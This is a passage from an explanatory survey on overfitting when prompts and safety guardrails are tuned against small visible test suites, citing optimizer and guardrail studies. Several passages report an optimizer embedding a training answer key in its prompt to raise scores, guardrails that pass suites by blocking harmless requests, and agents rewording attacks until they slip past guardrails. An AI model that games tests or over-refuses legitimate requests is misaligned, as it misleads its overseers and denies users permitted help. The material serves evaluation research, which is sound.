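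*Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (Hubis, Wu and Zhang, 2019) presents a system for developers who read the errors on a visible set and fix them. The system directly measures the difference between the visible set and a hidden one, instead of trying to calculate how misleading the visible score has become. It uses theory only to limit the error on the hidden set. Developers receive a coarse signal about the hidden set.

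The bounds describe worst cases, and a team would come near them only by using each result to learn as much as possible about the particular sample. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, tried to do this on ImageNet. Their attack submitted many sets of labels for the 50,000 test images, then combined them into one set, giving more weight to those that had scored well. In problems with two possible labels, the worst-case error after k submissions is of the order of √(k/n), where n is the number of test images. For 5,000 submissions that would be around 30 percentage points, whereas their best attack gained about three.

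Feldman and colleagues attribute part of that resistance to ImageNet's 1,000 possible labels, which make the right one harder to guess. A guardrail that either blocks or allows a message has only two. But they also think a well-meaning practitioner is unlikely to carry out such an elaborate attack by accident, and the same applies to the bank's team. A team that sees only scores and edits in good faith will probably do much better than the table suggests. A team that reads the failures and patches them one by one, however, can overfit without an elaborate attack.

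### Patching only the failures that turned up

The effect of case patches depends on how many types of failure make up the 5%. At a hypothetical Bank A, the 5% consists of 500 types, each occurring in 0.01% of requests. These might include questions about the technology fund from customers close to retirement and requests for a story about a wise banker. At Bank B, it consists of only five types, each occurring in 1% of requests. Both banks expect ten failures in 200 prompts. Each team then writes a perfect patch for every type it has seen, and the patches change nothing else. When the teams rerun their suites, neither finds a failure.

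A type that occurs with probability p is missing from a sample of 200 with probability (1 − p)²⁰⁰. That is 98% for Bank A's types and 13% for Bank B's. To get the failure rate that remains, multiply the number of types by the rate of each and by the chance that the team never saw it:

- Bank A: 500 × 0.01% × 0.980 = 4.9%
- Bank B: 5 × 1% × 0.134 = 0.67%

Ten patches took Bank A from 5% to 4.9%. Bank B got rid of most of its problem with four or five.

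Neither team knows how many types of failure exist, but the first run offers some evidence. Bank A's ten failures are nearly all of different types, while at Bank B the same types recur. The Good-Turing estimate uses how often types recur to estimate the probability that the next observation will be of a type not yet seen. It divides the number of types that have appeared exactly once by the number of observations. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the method to work by Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. For the banks, the types are types of failure and the observations are the 200 prompts.

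| Average over many samples of 200 | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in the first run | 10 | 10 |
| Different types among them | 9.9 | 4.3 |
| Types seen exactly once | 9.8 | 1.35 |
| Good-Turing estimate | 4.9% | 0.68% |
| True failure rate after patching | 4.9% | 0.67% |
| Failures on the rerun | 0 | 0 |

The team can make the estimate without knowing the number of types because two expressions are nearly equal for each rare type. A type with rate p appears exactly once in n prompts with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ after dividing by n. On average, the type contributes p(1 − p)ⁿ to the remaining failure rate. The two expressions differ only by a factor of 1 − p, which is close to 1 when the type is rare, and their totals over all types are also close.

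Rare types also make further testing less productive. Bank B could halve its remaining failure rate by testing about 69 more random prompts and patching what it found, while Bank A would need to test about 6,900. Rerunning the old 200 prompts wouldn't help either bank, because they contain no new types.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this reasoning to software testing by treating a program's behaviours like species in a rainforest. Ecologists use the rare species they have already found to estimate how many remain undiscovered. Böhme tested six open-source programs with a tool that automatically generates inputs, using 8.2 months of computing time in total. The estimates had fairly low bias and became more accurate as testing went on, even though the tool chose new inputs based on earlier ones. This supports using the estimate for prompts by analogy, but the study did not involve patching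 a language model.

With only 200 prompts, the estimate is rough. Bank A's count of types seen once will often be three higher or lower than its average, which moves the estimate by 1.5 percentage points. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) adds that the estimate is slightly biased and converges on the right answer only under some assumptions about how common the types are. The team also has to calculate the estimate from the first run, because after the patches there are no failures left to count and it would be zero.

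The estimate also depends on what counts as a type of failure. For both banks, it is about 5% if staff treat every failure as unique and zero if they file all ten under "investment advice". The sensible definition is that failures belong to the same type if a single patch would fix them. Staff can check this by writing a few variants of the failed prompt and seeing whether the patch fixes those too.

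Real edits are rarely perfect patches. A broad rule may fix failure types that nobody has seen, which makes the estimate too pessimistic. If the team found a rule that prevented nine in ten failures of every type, the estimate from Bank A's first run would still be 4.9%.

Edits can also cause new failures, which makes the estimate too optimistic. An added instruction might lead the model to neglect an older one, as may have happened when one of the bank's tests passed and later failed. If each of Bank A's ten patches causes a new failure in 0.1% of requests, and these don't overlap, the true rate rises from 4.9% to 5.9%, which is worse than before the team started. There is a 13% chance that none of the new failures shows up among the 200 prompts. If some do, the team will patch them too, and those patches may cause further failures.

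### What zero failures can establish

If an assistant passes n fresh prompts without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3/n on its true failure rate, with 95% confidence. An assistant with a true failure rate of p passes n random prompts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Zero failures in 200 fresh prompts therefore put the true rate below about 1.5%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 fresh prompts without a failure.

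Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that did not occur in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns them not to conclude from zero events that a treatment is harmless, and to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm. For the bank, the equivalent question is how much forbidden advice the grader catches. If it misses half, the bound applies only to the half it catches, and the limit on the true rate doubles to 3%.

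The rule doesn't hold for the 200 prompts that the team used to fix the assistant. A clean run on fresh prompts is evidence because an assistant with a true failure rate of 1.5% would have no failures only one time in twenty. But a team that patches every failure it sees will always get a clean run on the old prompts, whatever the true rate. Bank A has zero visible failures but a true rate of 4.9%, more than three times the limit the rule would give.

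If a team hears only "fail" until its first pass and then retires the suite, that pass is weaker evidence than a pass on a fresh suite but stronger than one on a suite whose failures the team has read. For a run with no failures, the team can replace Hoeffding's inequality with the exact probability and solve M(1 − p)ⁿ = δ for p, the upper bound on the true failure rate. With M = 50, the bound is 3.4% at 95% confidence. The general formula gives a much looser margin of 13 points because it has to hold for any failure rate, so it ignores the fact that counts vary less when failures are rare. If the team has seen failure counts for 50 rounds, the exact method gives an upper bound of 74%.

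A fresh set may also turn up one failure. After fixing it, the team has to decide how much the earlier results still count. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes an approach that Littlewood and Wright proposed in 1997 for safety-critical software, which keeps both the successes and the failure in the record and assumes that the fix changed nothing. This is stricter than starting again from zero, even though starting again discards all the previous successes.

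In one example, testing must show that the software has a 99% chance of handling its next 46 tasks correctly. If all failure rates are considered equally likely before testing, that takes 4,602 tasks without a failure. After one failure, the total required rises to 9,229, and after two to 13,855. A team that fixed the software after a failure on its tenth task and restarted the count would need only 4,612 in all. Counting the failure is stricter, but it may still not be strict enough for prompts, because it assumes that a fix at worst does nothing, and an edit to a system prompt can make other replies worse.

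## Do prompts tuned on a few examples hold up on new ones?

Most experiments on this question use an automated prompt optimizer, a program in which one language model reads test results and rewrites the prompt for another. The optimizer follows much the same loop as the bank's team, but usually to raise accuracy on questions with known answers, so the results apply to engineers and safety suites only by analogy. Across these experiments, the gap between scores on visible and new cases ranges from not measurable to about 20 percentage points.

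### Why a short prompt has little room to overfit

*Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives reason for optimism that tuned prompts hold up on new examples. It studies prompts for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. To sort photographs into ten classes, a developer writes a short prompt for each class, such as "This is a dog", and CLIP picks the class whose prompt fits the photograph best. Akinwande and colleagues wrote a search program to imitate an overeager prompt engineer. The program builds each prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, trying tokens from CLIP's vocabulary of 49,408 and keeping whichever gives the fewest errors on the training images.

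On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the resulting prompts misclassified 2.3% of the training images and 2.8% of the test images. The gap was half a percentage point, even though the search was far more exhaustive than any person's. The program also did not memorize wrong labels, whereas an ordinary neural network can learn even random ones. When Akinwande and colleagues replaced some of the training labels with wrong ones, accuracy fell on both the training and test images.

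Their explanation is that a prompt offers few choices. A network's weights can take a practically unlimited range of values, but a short prompt is a string of tokens from a finite list, and most such strings are gibberish. A PAC-Bayes bound turns this into a guarantee. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and "Bayes" refers to the use of a prior probability.) With probability at least 1 − δ, every prompt θ satisfies

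true error ≤ observed error + √((ln(1/P(θ)) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1)).

As before, n is the number of examples and δ is the accepted risk of error. P(θ) is the probability that a language model assigns to the text of the prompt without any information about the examples. The penalty ln(1/P(θ)) grows as this probability falls, so it is small for a likely prompt and large for a strange string of tokens. The terms ln(n/δ) and 2 are usually minor. Dividing by 2n − 1 shrinks the whole penalty as the number of examples grows.

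The formula is nearly the same as the one for M versions written in advance, with 1/P(θ) in place of M. A prompt with a probability of one in a million is penalized roughly as if it were the best of a million candidates. Unlike a bound based on counting versions, this one holds even if the developer has read every training example, because the penalty depends only on the final text and on a prior chosen without using the examples.

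For the CIFAR-10 prompts, the bound on test error was 6.3%, and the actual test error was 2.8%. The bound would have been 12.8% if every string of tokens had counted as equally likely. For human-written ImageNet prompts, the bound was 31.9% and the test error was 25.6%. These figures assume that CLIP had never trained on the images, which outsiders can't check because its training data is not public.

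The small gap widened when the search had fewer examples. When Akinwande and colleagues gave it only 20 images per class for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the error was 2.0% on those 200 images and 13.8% on the test images. With 100 classes and 20 images for each, the errors were 15.6% and 36.7%. The bound for the ten classes rose to 63%. Calculating back from the published figures gives a numerator between 150 and 160 for both CIFAR-10 results, so the prompts were about equally natural, but the denominator fell from about 100,000 to 399.

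A simple classifier trained on CLIP's internal representation of the same 200 images misclassified none of them and 3.8% of the test images. The classifier generalized better than the prompts, even though its PAC-Bayes bound was useless. A small space of possible prompts therefore makes a guarantee easier to prove, but it does not ensure that tuning a prompt on little data works better than training a classifier.

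The bank's suite also has 200 cases. Suppose a language model that has read the original system prompt gives each new word a probability of one in 20. Each word then adds ln 20, or about 3, to the penalty. The broad rule against recommending investments has 28 words. If it stopped every visible failure, the bound on the true failure rate would be 49% at 95% confidence. Ten case patches of 20 words each would push the bound above 100%, where it guarantees nothing. Both figures are worst cases, not predictions. The calculation still favours one general rule over ten patches, but 200 tests can guarantee little about either.

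*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) tightens the bound for small samples by using a better-informed prior. If the language model is first given a description of the task, it assigns a higher probability to sensible prompts for that task, so the bound penalizes them less. The theorem also lets a developer tune the prior on part of the data, but the bound then counts only the remaining examples.

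The test of this idea used a task similar to a guardrail's, deciding whether an online comment is hate speech. Over 200 steps, an optimizer tried prompts on up to 160 labelled comments, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the classifier.

| Prompt | Error on training comments | Error on test comments |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand: "Does this input contain hate speech?" | 17.5% to 20% | 14.5% |
| Tuned for accuracy: a 30-word definition | 8.7% | 14.1% |
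| Tuned for the bound: "Is this hate speech?" | 13.1% | 11.2% |

The definition listed characteristics such as race and religion and required an intent to harm or marginalize. It had by far the best score on the visible comments and did about as well as the handwritten question on new ones. The shortest prompt did better on new comments than on visible ones. With one dataset and so few prompts, a three-point difference on the new comments could be chance, but the accuracy-tuned prompt scored more than five points lower on new comments than on visible ones, which is consistent with overfitting. Even the best bound, 46.8% at 90% confidence, is far too loose to support a safety claim.

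### What happened when optimizers wrote longer prompts

More recent optimizers write instructions of hundreds or thousands of words, much closer to a product's system prompt. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 rewrite prompts for two smaller models over at most three rounds. The tasks included exam questions, competition mathematics, legal classification and removing personal details from queries. Each run had 40 to 90 visible cases. GPT-5 read the smaller model's failures on some of them, and results on the rest, the validation set, usually determined which version to keep. From the second round, GPT-5 could also see which validation cases its last edit had fixed or broken, but it never saw the test cases.

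In the 17 runs that ended with an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 percentage points on the validation cases and 5.2 on the test cases, so about two-thirds of the improvement carried over. Twelve of the runs improved on the validation cases, and three of those got worse on the test cases. Each of the three answered only one fewer test question correctly, which could easily be chance.

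In one case that the averages hide, GPT-5 replaced a model's one-line instruction to decide whether a statement is hearsay with a six-step procedure based on the legal definition. Validation accuracy rose from 76% to 96%, but on the 49 test questions the new prompt corrected seven wrong answers and introduced six new errors. The procedure was general and did not mention any test case, so an edit can read like a broad rule and still do little for new inputs.

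Mitra and Mahmud also tested the effect of giving an optimizer the test questions. They used an earlier variant of their method, with 30 training questions about hearsay and 64 test questions. The original prompt answered 44 of the 64 correctly. Two rounds of rewriting without the test questions raised this to 47, or 73.4%. When they supplied the same 64 questions as feedback, the score rose to 61, or 95.3%.

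This comes closest to what the bank's team does when it reads its failures and reruns the same suite. Seeing the questions raised the score on them by 22 points. But the comparison used a single random seed, and Mitra and Mahmud do not report how the second prompt did on new questions, so it may have been better than the first prompt in general, worse, or the same.

A small visible set can also fail to distinguish a good edit from a bad one. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) studied a judge made up of three copies of GPT-5.5, which debate whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. An optimizer rewrote the instructions for the three roles. Two of the rewritten versions each got 16 of 24 development cases right, while the original got 15. On 120 held-out cases, one of the two got 71 right and the other 61, while the original got 64.

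The better version told the sceptical debater to accept fair paraphrases, and to answer that a claim lacked support where it might otherwise have abstained. Ji's scoring counted abstentions as errors, and the better version's seven additional correct answers all came from cases where the original had abstained. Some of the difference may be noise, since the original's score varied by about 3.3 points between runs. Still, a developer who looked only at the 24 cases would have had no reason to prefer either version.

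In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap. Their agent searches a collection of news articles and writes reports with citations. Automated checks and judge models score each report from 0 to 1, depending on whether the answer is right and the cited pages support the claims. They used the same optimizer as Biddulph and Carroll, GEPA, which read the agent's work on 24 training tasks and compared whole prompts on 24 validation tasks.

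The best of GEPA's seven candidates scored 0.202 higher than the original prompt on the validation tasks, but only 0.079 higher on 500 test tasks about different topics. Reporting only the validation result would have overstated the improvement by a factor of about 2.6. Two repetitions with different random seeds also showed smaller improvements on the test tasks (0.130 and 0.112) than on the validation tasks (0.290 and 0.147).

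Nearly half of the winning prompt's words were an answer key listing training questions with their answers and sources. This was an obvious possible explanation for the gap, so Lumer and colleagues ran the prompt on the 24 training questions. It beat the original prompt by only 0.090, hardly more than it did on new topics. They conclude that the gap arose because GEPA kept the candidate with the highest score on 24 noisily graded tasks, and so selected partly for luck.

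Their published statistics make this plausible. The measured improvement on a random set of 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065. If six rewrites were equally good and their errors were independent, choosing the highest-scoring one would then inflate the result by about 0.08 on average. The observed gap in that run was 0.123.

*Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (Murin, 2026) found no gap in agreement between the notes used to tune its prompts and new ones. Three differently worded prompts asked a model to fill in the same form from hospital discharge notes, for instance by marking a kidney injury as present, absent or not documented. When one prompt repeatedly produced different answers from the other two, a larger model rewrote it using examples from a set of 150 notes. Two rounds of rewriting cut the targeted disagreements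 from 547 to 75. Murin then ran the finished prompts once on 150 notes that had not been used in the rewriting. The median agreement between prompts was 0.70 on both sets, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Agreement was slightly lower, between 0.65 and 0.67, in later samples of 500 to 5,000 notes. The study is a good example of using a held-out set exactly once, but it measures whether prompts give the same answer, which can be wrong. The result is also a median over many fields and three pairs of prompts, so overfitting in a few fields of one prompt might barely change it.

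### Why some gaps are larger than others

| Study | Visible cases behind the score | Result on them | Result on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akinwande and colleagues, ten classes | 50,000 | 2.3% errors | 2.8% errors |
| Akinwande and colleagues, ten classes | 200 | 2.0% errors | 13.8% errors |
| Madras and colleagues, tuned for accuracy | 160 or fewer | 8.7% errors | 14.1% errors |
| Murin | 150 | agreement of 0.70 | agreement of 0.70 |
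| Mitra and Mahmud, mean of 17 runs | 14 to 32 | +7.9 points | +5.2 points |
| Lumer and colleagues, first run | 24 | +0.202 | +0.079 |
| Ji, two versions | 24 | both +4.2 points | +5.8 and −2.5 points |

The number of cases has the clearest effect, because Akinwande and colleagues varied it while keeping the model and search method the same. Small sets also make scores unreliable. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate that a score based on ten cases from one benchmark of graduate-level questions has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. They ran six optimizers 105 times each, with at most 250 calls to the model per run. Depending on the optimizer, between 7% and 30% of the rewritten prompts scored more than a point lower on held-out tests than the starting prompt, "You are a helpful assistant."

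The bank's team writes its rules in response to failures, and it has only ten of them, so its sample for finding a general rule is smaller than most in the table. Its full set of 200 tests does give a steadier score than a set of 24 would.

Seeing the cases does the most damage when leaked details can raise the score. In the hearsay experiment, the score depended entirely on giving the right answer, so information about the answers could raise it a lot. Lumer and colleagues' agent already gave an acceptable answer to 92% of the training questions with its original prompt. Most of its remaining room for improvement was in citations, where an answer key was little help. The bank's tests are more like the hearsay questions, because a rule for recognizing the test and refusing is enough to pass.

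Hiding all the failures would have a drawback too, because a developer who knows why a response failed has a better chance of finding the general fault. When Lumer and colleagues gave GEPA only an overall score, its prompts scored 0.021 below the original on held-out tasks, compared with 0.075 above it when GEPA received separate comments on each fault. They ran each version only twice. Liu and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction. Without examples of failures, their optimizer's prompts scored 0.9 points lower on held-out tests.

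Reusing the same cases can even help over a few rounds. Liu and colleagues' optimizer normally compares candidate prompts on one fixed set of 10 to 30 cases. When they drew new cases at every step, accuracy on held-out tests fell from 71.6% to 70.2%. Comparing two prompts on the same cases is fairer because some of the luck in the draw affects both. Part of the drop may instead have come from rescoring the current prompt after every draw, which used up calls.

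The length of the prompt and the kind of edit are harder to separate. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, describe how optimizers accumulate narrow rules. If a model miscounts the objects in a list, a broad rule would tell it to write out each item before counting. A narrow one would tell it to count tomatoes as vegetables. Fu and colleagues define a prompt's inefficiency as

length in tokens × (1 − average scope of its rules),

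where the scope of a rule runs from 0 to 1 and expresses how relevant it is across all the inputs of interest. A long prompt made up of broad rules can therefore be efficient, and a single exception in a short prompt costs little. The bank's ten case patches would do badly on both counts.

Scope can't be measured exactly, so the optimizer TextReg uses a language model to judge it. The model classifies each proposed correction as a general rule, a patch for a specific case or a change of style, and TextReg keeps only the general rules. It also checks whether each new version of the prompt is longer or narrower than the last, and requests a rewrite if it is.

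Fu and colleagues tuned prompts on logic puzzles with three objects and tested them on versions with five and seven. With prompts from TextGrad, an optimizer without these checks, the small model Phi-3.5-Mini solved 46.1% of the five-object puzzles, fewer than the 57.0% it solved with an unoptimized request to reason step by step. With TextReg's prompts, it solved 57.9%.

That did not happen everywhere. On another kind of puzzle, Llama 3.1 solved 69.7% with TextGrad's prompts, compared with 58.8% with the plain request and 79.7% with TextReg's prompts. Fu and colleagues tuned all the prompts on a model other than the four they tested, so the change of model may account for some of the losses.

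How well a prompt holds up depends on how much the new cases differ from the original ones, as well as on how many original cases there were. Fu and colleagues point out that a prompt full of narrow rules may keep doing well on held-out cases from the same source and fail only when the task becomes harder or shifts. Liu and colleagues moved prompts between five tasks and found an average improvement of 7.1 points on the task each prompt was written for and a loss of 0.3 on the others. That isn't a problem for a prompt meant for one task. But it means that if the bank held back half of its staff's own test prompts, it would learn little about how well its prompt works for customers who phrase their requests differently.

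### Does an optimizer overfit in the way an engineer would?

None of these experiments directly compared engineers with an optimizer by giving both the same visible cases and testing their prompts on new ones. The closest comparison uses a baseline that Lumer and colleagues call a hand-written recipe. It raised the score on 100 held-out tasks by 0.047, which is 57% of the 0.083 gain from GEPA's full prompt. Lumer and colleagues infer that a practitioner could write down the rules and get most of the benefit.

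The evidence for that is weak. The researchers made the recipe by deleting the answer key from GEPA's winning prompt, so people only had to recognize good rules the optimizer had already found. The 95% confidence interval for the recipe's improvement also includes zero, running from −0.011 to 0.106.

An engineer has some advantages over an optimizer. Akinwande and colleagues' search could try tens of thousands of tokens at each position, while the students in Lee and Kahng's study made about four revisions each. Someone who makes fewer attempts is less likely to select a wording that passes by luck. The bank's staff also know the policy behind the tests, so they can write a rule against personal advice before seeing any failure. They may also recognize that a customer asking about a bond fund poses the same problem as one asking about the technology fund.

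Optimizers can have safeguards against overfitting that an engineer in a hurry lacks. Mitra and Mahmud instructed GPT-5 to prefer abstract rules and never to reuse the scenario of a case it had seen, even with the names changed. They then searched the prompts for eight-word sequences that also appeared in the benchmark questions. They found none in 16 of the 19 prompts and only stock phrases in the other three. GEPA had no such restriction in Lumer and colleagues' experiment, and its first accepted edit included part of an answer key. How much an optimizer overfits therefore depends partly on its instructions, and the same may be true of a team whose manager asks only that the tests pass.

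People can also leak information in a way that an optimizer with no access to the held-out set can't, because an engineer who has read a held-out case may remember it through every later edit. Mitra and Mahmud mention an earlier project on hearsay questions, *Trace2Policy*, in which a human curator refined the decision rules. During the first round, the curator read errors from the held-out set as well.

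The starting point also differs. Many of the original prompts in these experiments were only a line or two long and failed on a quarter to a half of the cases, so simple general advice could improve them a lot. For example, Mitra and Mahmud's optimizer often had the model write out its reasoning before answering. By contrast, the bank's assistant fails 5% of its tests. If its prompt already contains the obvious general instructions, more of the remaining failures may be odd cases that developers are tempted to patch.

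Engineers may also keep editing for longer than researchers do. Mitra and Mahmud stopped after three rounds, Lumer and colleagues after 240 runs of the agent, and Liu and colleagues after 250 calls, whether or not any visible cases still failed. The bank's team keeps going until none fail. By then it has also fixed the failures that its general rules didn't fix, which are the ones most likely to have received a case patch.

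## What has been seen in safety guardrails and deployed products?

Studies of guardrails and products are closer to the bank's situation than the optimizer experiments are, because many of the errors they measure are unsafe replies. But most give only indirect evidence about overfitting by developers, because some tested trained classifiers rather than edited text, and others changed a prompt but had no held-out set.

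### How to pass a safety suite by blocking too much

Safety suites differ from ordinary task tests partly because failures can be very rare. If a bank's assistant gave forbidden advice in one conversation in 10,000, staff would need to read about 300,000 random conversations to find 30 examples. Teams therefore write attacks themselves or take them from public collections, so the failure rate on such a suite is not the rate customers experience.

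Attackers can also adapt by rewording a request for a forbidden answer until a version gets through. In *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent refined its attacks on a guardrail while another added rules to stop them. The rules blocked almost no harmless queries but stopped only 45% of the attacks.

A guardrail that blocks everything would pass a test suite containing only harmful requests. A team therefore also has to include harmless requests, and consider the share of harmful requests that the guardrail allows together with the share of harmless requests that it blocks.

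*A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (Slater, 2025) tested Llama Guard 4, a model trained to classify messages as safe or unsafe. The model caught 92% of 520 attacks but flagged 224 of 520 harmless prompts, or 43%. If a product received 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, a guardrail with those rates would stop 92 harmful messages and about 4,300 harmless ones.

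*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that Uber uses for its customer-facing AI agents. A language model compares each message with an allowlist, a written list of what the agent is there to do, and approves or blocks it. When Pal and colleagues compared models for this job, a small model let through 11% of a set of attacks, and the model they eventually chose let through 15%. The small model would have looked better if they had tested only attacks, but it approved only 49% of the most frequent legitimate requests, while the chosen model approved all of them.

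Changing the guardrail's text led to the same trade-off. Adding a blocklist of forbidden requests to the allowlist cut wrongly approved messages from 4.7% to 2.0%, but it raised wrongly blocked messages from 3.6% to 8.2% and lowered overall accuracy by a percentage point.

The over-blocking rate also depends on how a team labels mixed messages, such as one asking a bank for both its current savings rates and a fund recommendation. Uber's guardrail blocked 92% of such messages. The share of legitimate messages it wrongly blocked was 3.6% when Pal and colleagues labeled mixed messages as ones to block, and 17.1% when they labeled them as ones to approve.

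Huang and colleagues also had AI agents fix ten known vulnerabilities in a web application for pharmacies. With a comparison method, the attack stopped working for up to 60% of the vulnerabilities only because the patch had broken the service. They found this by checking that the service still ran after each repair. Including harmless requests in a safety suite similarly checks that the product still works after a prompt edit.

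An automated search can also exploit this loophole. Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, scored combinations of safety instructions and filters for Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The score gave successful attacks a weight of 80%, harmful replies to harmless prompts 10% and delay 10%. There was no penalty for refusing a harmless prompt. With a reliable grader, an assistant that refused everything would have scored best, since a short refusal is safe and quick.

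### Why one guardrail's accuracy fell by 57 points

Combining the two error rates into one accuracy figure is also a problem, because the figure depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. This affects *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, the study mentioned earlier in which a guardrail scored 91.0% on public prompts and 33.8% on new ones. It tested ten guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from published collections, about 800 harmful and 500 harmless, and on 145 prompts written for the study, 135 harmful and 10 harmless. A guardrail that allowed every message would have scored about 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a drop of more than 30 points without any overfitting.

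The study also gives each guardrail's accuracy on all harmful prompts and on all harmless prompts, with the sets combined. The share of harmful prompts each guardrail caught in each set can be calculated from these figures, but only as a range, because they don't show how many of the ten harmless new prompts the guardrail allowed.

| Guardrail | Accuracy, public set | Accuracy, new set | Harmful prompts caught, public set | Harmful prompts caught, new set |
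|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was much worse at catching harmful prompts in the new set than in the public set. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B was not much worse at catching the new ones, although its accuracy fell by 26 points. It missed most harmful prompts in both sets, but its accuracy on the public set was higher partly because it correctly allowed harmless prompts there.

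IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest accuracy drop, 6.5 points, which is within the new set's 8.2-point margin of error. It caught about half of the harmful prompts in both sets and wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless ones. A small drop doesn't prove that a guardrail is good, since random guessing would also catch half of the harmful prompts in both sets. Granite-Guardian still did better than Qwen3Guard-8B on the new prompts.

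The harder style of the new prompts could also explain Qwen3Guard-8B's drop. In one of them, the user claims to work for a vendor and asks how to access the company's vendor database. The author acknowledges a possible bias towards styles of attack that seemed likely to succeed.

The author also tested five of the guardrails with seven instruction templates each. Qwen3Guard-8B's overall accuracy varied by only one point, the least of the five, even though it had the largest drop on new prompts. A guardrail with stable results under reworded instructions may therefore still fail on new kinds of attack. However, these guardrails learned their task through training, so the results apply to edited prompts only by analogy.

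### Did revised guardrail rules work on new cases?

Pal and colleagues offer more direct evidence, because they revised a guardrail's text in response to its failures without changing the model's weights. Their benchmark contains messages to and from four kinds of assistant, for office files and email, workplace chat, banking, and travel. They wrote an allowlist for each assistant, examined the messages that the guardrail had wrongly approved or blocked, and then made the wording more precise, for instance by narrowing entries that were too broad. Accuracy on the benchmark rose from 93.2% to 95.9%.

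To check for overfitting, the researchers split the benchmark in half. The original allowlist scored 92.4% on one half, and the revised allowlist scored 96.0% on the other, which they had not used for the revision. They also split the benchmark into thirds and revised the allowlist twice. Accuracy rose from 91.9% to 96.1% and then to 96.7%, each time on a new third. They concluded that the revisions had improved the rules rather than overfitting them to the benchmark.

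This comparison probably overstates the improvement, because the two versions were tested on different messages. The original allowlist scored 93.2% on the whole benchmark and 92.4% on the first half, so it must have scored about 94.0% on the second half, assuming both figures cover the same messages. The second half was therefore easier, and the revision improved accuracy on it by about two points, not 3.6. By the same reasoning, the share of forbidden messages that got through fell from about 8.8% to 4.8%, which is still a substantial improvement on unseen messages.

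The unseen messages may also have closely resembled the ones that informed the revision. Pal and colleagues generated 582 messages from templates with interchangeable names, addresses and amounts, and about 17% of the 2,076 messages they assembled for the four assistants were repeats, so an attack in one half could easily have had a near-copy in the other. For updates to Uber's live guardrails, they describe a stricter split that keeps near-duplicates and attacks from the same campaign on one side. They also stopped after one or two revisions.

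Slater automated the whole loop, using GPT-4o to check each reply from a small open model and withhold the unsafe ones, and GPT-4 Turbo to turn each failure into a filter rule that would block similar messages in future. Some rules looked for a pattern of words, while others measured how similar a message was to an earlier attack.

The rules caught 68.5% of the attacks that had not been used to write them, before those attacks reached the model. Only 45 of the 159 rules caught any of these attacks. The other 114 may have been patches for individual cases, although a rule can also go unused because the test contains no attack of its type. The system as a whole did not let through a larger share of unseen attacks than of familiar ones, but that was because GPT-4o checked the reply to every message the rules allowed. A team that looked only at the system's overall result would not notice how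 narrow many of the rules were.

### What happens when a developer adds instructions?

Abdulkadir's experiment resembles what a developer might do by hand. It used four short instructions, two against jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) and two against writing malware. Each instruction could be on or off, and the filter on the model's replies had three settings, which gave 48 combinations. Abdulkadir tested them on 50 malware requests, 50 jailbreaks and 50 harmless prompts. The same classifier filtered the replies and graded them.

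The instructions had no clear effect on malware requests. With the filter off, the classifier counted 48% of these requests as successful attacks when the prompt contained none of the instructions, and an average of 50% across the 15 combinations that contained at least one.

With the filter on, one of the two best results was 38%, from the "strict" setting without any added instructions. The "mild" setting scored 44%. But the strict setting replaced a reply only when the classifier's estimated probability of harm was at least 80%, while the mild setting's threshold was 50%. Given the same replies, the strict filter would never block more than the mild one, so its better score was probably luck.

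If the filter replaced every reply that the classifier flagged as harmful, the same classifier should have found almost nothing left to flag, yet it counted 44% of the attacks as successful. This is probably because it evaluates the request together with the reply and flags some exchanges because of the request, even if the reply is a refusal. Abdulkadir acknowledges that using the same classifier to filter replies and grade attacks biases the results. The study had no held-out prompts, so a developer who chose the best of the 48 combinations would have selected partly for luck and partly for the classifier's mistakes.

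Instructions can also improve performance on one task and worsen it on another. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, added general rules to the prompts of two small models and gave them 30 tests on each of three tasks. The tasks included extracting information into a strict data format and answering questions from supplied documents with citations.

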